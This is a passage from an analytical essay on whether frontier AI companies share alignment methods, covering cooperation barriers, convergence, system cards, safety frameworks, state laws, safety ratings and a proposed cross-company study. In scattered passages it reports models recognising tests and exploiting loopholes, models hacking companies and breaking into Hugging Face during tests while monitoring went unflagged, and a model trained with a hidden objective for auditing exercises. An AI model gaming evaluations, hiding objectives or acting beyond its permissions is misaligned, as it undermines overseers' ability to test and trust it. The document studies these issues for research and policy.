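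The companies' terms of use create a different barrier. Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude to build competing products. WIRED reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access for breaking this rule, shortly after the two companies had tested each other's models. Anthropic said that OpenAI could still have access for safety tests and benchmarks. However, researchers who learn from a rival's model how to make their own more honest are also improving a competing product, so it may not always be obvious whether the rule allows a piece of alignment research.

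Companies also worry that cooperation could break competition law. Felstead describes how the possibility of a lawsuit might discourage them even if they would probably win, and cites Anthropic's 2024 request for guidance on what the law allows. But in September 2026, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and didn't need a waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Two senators had proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about certain dangers. These include loss of control over AI systems, so the exemption would be closer to alignment than the Forum's three categories are.

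If companies can't exchange methods, they are likely to repeat each other's work. Suppose five companies each spend six months finding out that the same method fails. Together they spend 30 months learning something that one could have told the others after six. Felstead lists exchanging alignment methods and measures as one way companies could cooperate, partly because it would avoid this kind of waste.

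Duplicated work is poor evidence for separate traditions, though, because teams that keep repeating each other's experiments must have chosen the same problems. If they also used similar methods and got the same result, they would have more in common than they realised.

### Convergence and copying

If several companies independently settled on the same method, that would be strong evidence that they shared a paradigm. Suppose a problem has ten plausible solutions and three companies each choose one without knowing what the others have done. If they share no standards and choose at random, all three will agree only 1 per cent of the time. If they have learned from the same exemplars, and each has a 70 per cent chance of choosing the solution those exemplars favour, all three will agree about 34 per cent of the time, or 34 times as often.

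Suppose that one company publishes its solution and the other two can read it. Each might have a 90 per cent chance of adopting it if they share a paradigm, and a 70 per cent chance if they don't, because copying takes little work and customers may expect it. Both would adopt it 81 per cent of the time with a shared paradigm and 49 per cent of the time without one, so a shared paradigm makes agreement less than twice as likely.

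Someone who initially saw a 20 per cent chance of a shared paradigm should raise it to about 90 per cent after independent agreement, but only to about 29 per cent after agreement that results from copying. These numbers are illustrative.

Independent agreement is weaker evidence of a shared paradigm if one solution is obviously cheaper or easier than the rest. If three companies without a shared paradigm each had a 60 per cent chance of choosing that solution, all three would choose it about 22 per cent of the time. Their agreement would then be hardly better evidence than if they had copied each other. Agreement is strongest as evidence when the companies choose something other than the obvious solution.

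Copying can still be a sign that a paradigm is spreading. Most electricians learned Franklin's theory from Franklin or his followers instead of discovering it themselves. But it matters why a company copies. If OpenAI adopted one of Anthropic's methods because its staff found Anthropic's evidence convincing, the two companies would share a standard for solutions. They might not share one if OpenAI adopted the method because customers liked Claude.

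The companies' use of written rules is the best case to examine. DeepMind's paper on Sparrow appeared in September 2022 and Anthropic's paper on Constitutional AI that December. Three months is a short time to plan, run and write up a large project, so the teams had probably started independently. Their methods differed somewhat, since DeepMind relied on people to judge whether a rule had been broken and Anthropic relied more on AI. Both had started from the 2017 method, which made written standards for the judges a fairly natural next step.

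The later agreement looks more like copying. Anthropic acknowledged that the constitution it published for Claude in 2023 included principles taken from Sparrow's rules. OpenAI's methods came later, with "Rules-Based Rewards", which VentureBeat mentions, in 2024 and deliberative alignment that December. By then OpenAI's researchers could read both earlier papers, and Glaese had joined OpenAI. This history is good evidence that the companies' research traditions are not isolated from each other, but only modest evidence that the companies agree on how to tell when alignment has worked.

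An agreement between companies to do the same thing is even weaker evidence. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) compares it to FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, it would support outside tests before a model's release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. The planners were still debating whether it should run its own tests.

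If the authority succeeds, the companies' evaluations will probably become more alike. That could be very useful, and staff who use the same tests for years may come to share exemplars. But convergence would be harder to interpret, because the companies would have promised to use the same tests whether or not their researchers thought them the best.

Secrecy makes independent discoveries more likely and harder to notice. GCHQ and the American cryptographers found the same methods because they knew the same mathematics, but outsiders couldn't know this until GCHQ released its files. Two AI companies might already have solved the same alignment problem in the same way without knowing about each other's work.

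Researchers could look for this kind of agreement without opening any company's files. In early 2025, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four of its own teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective. Three of the teams found it. The companies could repeat the exercise with one team from each company and a new model that none of the teams had seen. Each team would record its methods, conclusion and confidence before hearing from the others. If the teams chose similar methods and accepted the same evidence, it would be hard to argue that they belonged to separate traditions. If each team found something different and was unconvinced by the others, they would look much more like the electricians before Franklin.

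## Evidence about company practice beyond research papers

Until the companies agree to an exercise like that, outsiders have to learn about their methods from documents written for other purposes. Companies publish system cards, risk reports and safety frameworks to inform customers and satisfy regulators, while other organisations test their models, rate their conduct and interview their staff. This material covers a good deal of work that never becomes a paper, but someone always selects what it includes, usually the company.

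### What system cards reveal

System cards are most informative about tests for dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares what nine companies had disclosed about their leading models by June 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all used VCT, a set of questions about fixing problems in virology experiments, and OpenAI used 350 held-back questions from SecureBio, the group behind VCT. Anthropic and xAI also both used Cybench, a collection of hacking challenges. Anyone reading the cards can therefore see that the companies share some tools, but these tools measure the risk of misuse. Companies could test a model's knowledge of viruses in the same way and still have completely different ways of making it honest.

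Other decisions depend on evidence that is never published. Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.7 was close to automating the company's own research. It relied on the trend in its models' capabilities and the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to staff and observed how they worked. It also ran tests on specific tasks but did not use them for this decision. Anthropic was open about how it decided, but no outsider can repeat the assessment or know whether someone at OpenAI would have reached the same conclusion.

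*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 developers and found that most disclosed evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks but gave limited information about how they conducted them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, an overlap that can inflate scores.

The model in the card may also differ from the one that staff use. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI, who doubts that the tests companies publish before a release represent how they have used the model. He was generalising from a few incidents, but both companies involved have confirmed part of what he described. Anthropic said its models lacked the monitoring used on public versions when they hacked three companies during tests. OpenAI said it had deliberately left safeguards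 off in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Even a test of the right model may mislead. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them.

Reports on such incidents can reveal more about a company's methods than a system card does, because the company didn't choose the event that prompted them. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident showed that its monitoring had failed to flag what the models were doing. A system card that only listed monitoring among the safeguards would have left a better impression. But the company still writes the incident report, and incident reports cover only failures that somebody noticed.

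Risk reports, in which a company argues that its models are safe enough, contain more of its reasoning. Some will go only to governments. Meta, for example, has promised to give the authorities, where appropriate, summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

### Twelve frameworks with similar headings

A safety framework explains how a company will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these on nine elements. All twelve include safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a plan for updates. Nine include capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would need stronger protection. Seven include a commitment to test models in a way that brings out their full abilities.

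The companies are less alike than the headings suggest. OpenAI's "high" threshold for biological weapons depends on whether a model meaningfully helps novices to create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's depends on how much expected harm a model would add by helping people with low to medium resources, compared with a world without generative AI. If a model made a known weapon easier to build but very few people were likely to try, it could cross OpenAI's threshold but perhaps not DeepMind's. The two companies could therefore reach different decisions from the same score on the same test.

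Careful readers can disagree about what a framework contains, depending on how strong a promise they require. METR lists version 3.0 of DeepMind's framework among the eight with conditions for halting development. The Future of Life Institute read the same version and found no commitment to pause. It noted that the wording was "we would put on hold" in the first version, that the response "may involve" a pause in the second, and that the third had no equivalent.

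The frameworks also cover alignment less than their reputation might suggest. In METR's comparison, only DeepMind, Naver and xAI name misalignment or loss of control among the threats they cover. Meta has since added loss of control, and Anthropic covers it in a separate compliance document. These additions could reflect growing scientific agreement, but the companies also had legal deadlines to meet.

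The frameworks also have a common source. METR itself introduced the idea in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of their own. Their resemblance is therefore poor evidence that the companies reached the same conclusions independently.

### What the law requires

Some of these documents are now compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that includes how they define and assess capability thresholds. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. The Future of Life Institute lists matching provisions in New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

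The states differ in how they enforce this. From 1 January 2027, large developers in New York will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois will go further and require annual independent audits from 2028 (law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

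Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they are meeting their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to run evaluations that are at least state of the art. The code's examples include red-teaming, studies of how much a model helps people do harm, and model organisms. Signatories must also define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

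These rules mostly produce information about policies, test results and incidents. A company could comply with the three American provisions on risk assessments without disclosing how it trained a model to be honest, which methods it had abandoned, or what evidence its researchers found convincing. The European code comes closer to scientific method because it calls for valid and reproducible evaluations. But a test can be reproducible without being public, since a company's own staff or a regulator could repeat it.

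SB 53 also leaves the most important choices to the companies, because it requires them to describe their thresholds but doesn't set common ones. If the Illinois auditors check each company against its own framework, two companies with very different standards could both pass. We could test whether the rules had standardised decisions by giving one company's test results to the person who makes release decisions at another and seeing whether the two companies reach the same decision. Nobody is known to have tried this.

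The rules may still lead to some standardisation, because companies that have to answer the same questions every few months have a reason to buy the same tests and hire the same experts. This seems to have begun with biological and cyber risks. It would be much harder with alignment, because researchers haven't yet developed an accepted test that regulators could require.

### People who see inside several companies

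Outside evaluators are among the few people who can compare companies firsthand. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of both Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. An evaluator who works with two companies can ask both models the same questions and may also notice how each company's staff set up a test, argue about it and decide what it means. Those observations about staff would be especially useful for judging whether companies have separate traditions, but they rarely get into an evaluator's report.

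Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* warns that frontier companies are disclosing less and that independent tests do not always confirm what developers report, which is a good reason to want outside examiners. But the company usually decides who gets access and what they can examine. They also can't tell from a finished model how its developers trained it or how many other methods the developers tried first.

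The Future of Life Institute found that DeepMind and OpenAI offered some of their testers financial compensation, and that other companies disclosed little about their testers' independence or freedom to publish. A paid test can still be accurate, but payment makes it risky to treat several favourable reports as independent confirmation, especially if the company could have chosen other testers or withheld an unfavourable report.

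### When a rating measures openness

Ratings summarize much of this material for busy readers. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which explicitly measures disclosure, scored companies on 100 indicators in its 2025 edition. The average score fell to about 41, from 58 the year before. Part of the drop came from changes to the index itself. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains that the team had changed the indicators, made several of them harder to meet and added new companies. Some of the drop did reflect less disclosure. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

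IBM scored highest, at 95. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. IBM's higher score doesn't show that it knows more about alignment than Anthropic does. Wan and colleagues also found that companies scored considerably higher if they prepared their own transparency reports, so the score partly reflects how much effort a company put into the exercise.

The AI Safety Index is easier to misread because it is meant to grade safety practices. Seven experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators and could weight the indicators as they saw fit. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 out of 4.3. OpenAI's 2.28 is a C+ in the institute's text but a C in its table, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the C.

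One of the 37 indicators, "Technical AI Safety Research", is a count of publications relevant to extreme risks. The institute extended a list by Stein-Perlman to the end of May 2026 and counted 46 for Anthropic, 40 for Google DeepMind, 28 for OpenAI, nine for Meta, four for Alibaba and none for the other four companies. The institute presents safety research as a sign that a company is investing in the problem, but a company that does a lot of research and publishes little will get a low count.

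Anthropic published 46 projects and OpenAI 28, so OpenAI would have done as many projects as Anthropic if it published them at about 61 per cent of Anthropic's rate. If Anthropic published 60 per cent of its projects and OpenAI 30 per cent, Anthropic would have done about 77 and OpenAI about 93. Nobody outside the companies knows the real rates, but a twofold difference is enough to reverse the ranking, and former staff have described policy differences between the companies that could easily be that large.

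Trends in the count are ambiguous for the same reason. DeepMind's total fell from 13 in 2023 to 11 in 2024 and 9 in 2025. The decline could reflect less research, stricter review or, with numbers this small, chance.

Publication counts of zero are even harder to interpret. The Chinese company Z.ai had no publications on the list. It told the institute that it had an unpublished internal strategy for existential risk, and that it logged and monitored its staff's use of its models. The reviewers gave it an F for existential safety, the same grade as DeepSeek, which had no public strategy and did not answer the survey. Z.ai's strategy may be useless, and the reviewers had no way to check. But an F in this domain officially means "no credible strategy", which is a stronger claim than saying that outsiders haven't seen one.

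The institute acknowledges that it cannot easily tell poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose. It also has to assume that official reports are truthful. Its survey filled some gaps, but only five of the nine companies answered.

### Why silence deserves no credit but some benefit of the doubt

There is a good case for giving companies no credit for evidence they withhold. They could release it, and much of the risk falls on other people. If raters gave credit for unpublished work, every company would claim to have done plenty and would have less reason to publish.

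A rating meant to hold companies to account can reasonably score missing evidence as zero, because this puts the burden of proof on the company. But for someone estimating how mature a field is, scoring missing work as zero would be a guess about that work, and probably a bad one.

A supporter of the stricter view might answer that silence is itself evidence, because companies with good results would want to show them. Economists have a well-known argument of this kind. Suppose the quality of companies' safety work is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and outsiders assume any company that doesn't publish is average, at 50. Every company above 50 then gains by publishing. The remaining companies average 25, so those above 25 publish too, and so on until only the worst stay silent.

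The argument assumes that publishing costs nothing. In fact, it takes staff time and may help rivals or alarm lawyers. Let c be the cost, measured in the same points as quality, and let t be the quality at which a company is indifferent between publishing and keeping quiet. If it publishes, it gets t − c. If it keeps quiet, outsiders assume that it has the average quality of the silent companies, which is t/2. So:

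t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c

If companies lose 20 points by publishing, those below 40 keep quiet, and their average quality is 20. If companies lose 40 points, those below 80 keep quiet, and their average is 40. In both cases, outsiders are right to think less of a silent company but would be wrong to rate its quality at zero. The more companies lose by publishing, the less outsiders can infer from silence. These numbers are invented, and real companies also vary in how much they would lose by publishing.

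Silence is even weaker evidence about whether companies use the same methods. A company may want customers to know that its safety work is good, but it gains very little by proving that its methods match everyone else's, and it might even prefer to seem original. This weakness in the evidence matters because a field's maturity depends a great deal on shared methods.

### What interviews have found

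*Big Picture AI Safety*, which the research organisation FAR.AI published in 2024, is based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The premise was that many of the field's ideas existed only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI companies and shared offices. The interviewer found more opposition to standard views than expected, and concluded that the field was more divided on important questions than an outsider might infer.

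That is a useful warning against assuming that unpublished opinion must be more settled than published opinion. But the interviews are now historical, since they date from when the field was reacting to GPT-4, and they deliberately avoided technical detail. The questions were about when human-level AI would arrive, how it might cause a catastrophe and what people should do about it. Researchers can disagree on such questions and still share a normal science, as chemists did when they disagreed about atoms.

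Seven people accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI to some degree, and two explicitly rejected it. The other eight did not necessarily reject it, because not every subject came up in every interview. The questions changed as the project went on, and the interviewer chose people partly for a range of opinions, which would tend to exaggerate disagreement. On the other hand, nobody was available from MIRI, an influential organisation that several participants criticised.

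Later researchers, such as Li and colleagues, have asked more about practice, but nobody has published interviews comparing how alignment researchers at different frontier companies decide that a problem is solved.

### A study that could observe hidden practice

An independent team could learn a lot by combining interviews, a shared test case and confidential audits. It would start by interviewing, say, 12 alignment researchers at each of three companies and 12 more at universities and nonprofits, with the same mix of specialisms and experience in each group. The team would choose people at random from staff lists, because press offices and personal contacts would tend to suggest people with similar views.

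Every participant would answer the same questions. The main one would be: "Which five solved problems should a new colleague study, and how do you know that they are solved?" People could describe unpublished cases in general terms. Coders who didn't know where anyone worked would then decide which answers referred to the same case, and the team would calculate how often two people named at least one case in common. Different arrangements should produce different patterns:

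| Arrangement | Overlap within a company | Overlap between companies | Overlap with outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared hidden paradigm | High | High | Low |
| Separate company traditions | High | Low | Low |
| Shared public paradigm | High | High | High |
| No paradigm | Low | Low | Low |

The real results would probably be more mixed. Interpretability researchers might have a shared public paradigm while people who design a model's character do not, so the team would need to report each specialism separately. With only three people per specialism at each company, the team could detect only large differences.

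People don't always work the way they say they do, so the team would also give every company's alignment staff the same case. This could be a written file on a model that had stopped misbehaving after a change in training and showed some signs of recognising the tests. Unlike an exercise with a live model, a written file would not require anyone to share software. Each group would separately name the most likely cause, choose three experiments and state in advance what result would convince it that the problem was solved. Each would also predict the other groups' answers, which groups with a shared paradigm should be able to do fairly well.

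The best file would come from a real but unpublished case, so the team could compare the answers with what happened. The company that supplied the case would sit out that round. Using one case from each company would prevent any of them from always having the advantage of a familiar problem.

The audits would show how common each method was. At each company, auditors would get a list of the alignment projects started in the previous year, including abandoned ones, and check it against records of computer use. They would take a random sample of these projects and record which methods and tests each one used, whether it worked, whether anyone had repeated it and whether the company had published it. They would release only combined totals.

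Even a modest sample of unpublished projects would narrow the uncertainty. If 60 out of 100 randomly chosen unpublished projects used a particular method, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 50 to 70 per cent. In the earlier example of a half-hidden field, the possible share of all work using the method would narrow from 20–70 per cent to 45–55 per cent.

Publishing only totals would still leave the companies some risk. If two companies took part, each could subtract its own figures from the total and learn the other's exactly. If three did, each could learn the sum for its two rivals. Including Meta and xAI and rounding the results would give better protection.

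The auditors would also have to classify projects the same way at every company, which would be difficult if companies barred them from working at more than one. They could practise on published projects until they mostly agreed, then each go to a different company. They would still have to rely on staff to explain what an unfamiliar project was for, and a company could describe an embarrassing project as something else.
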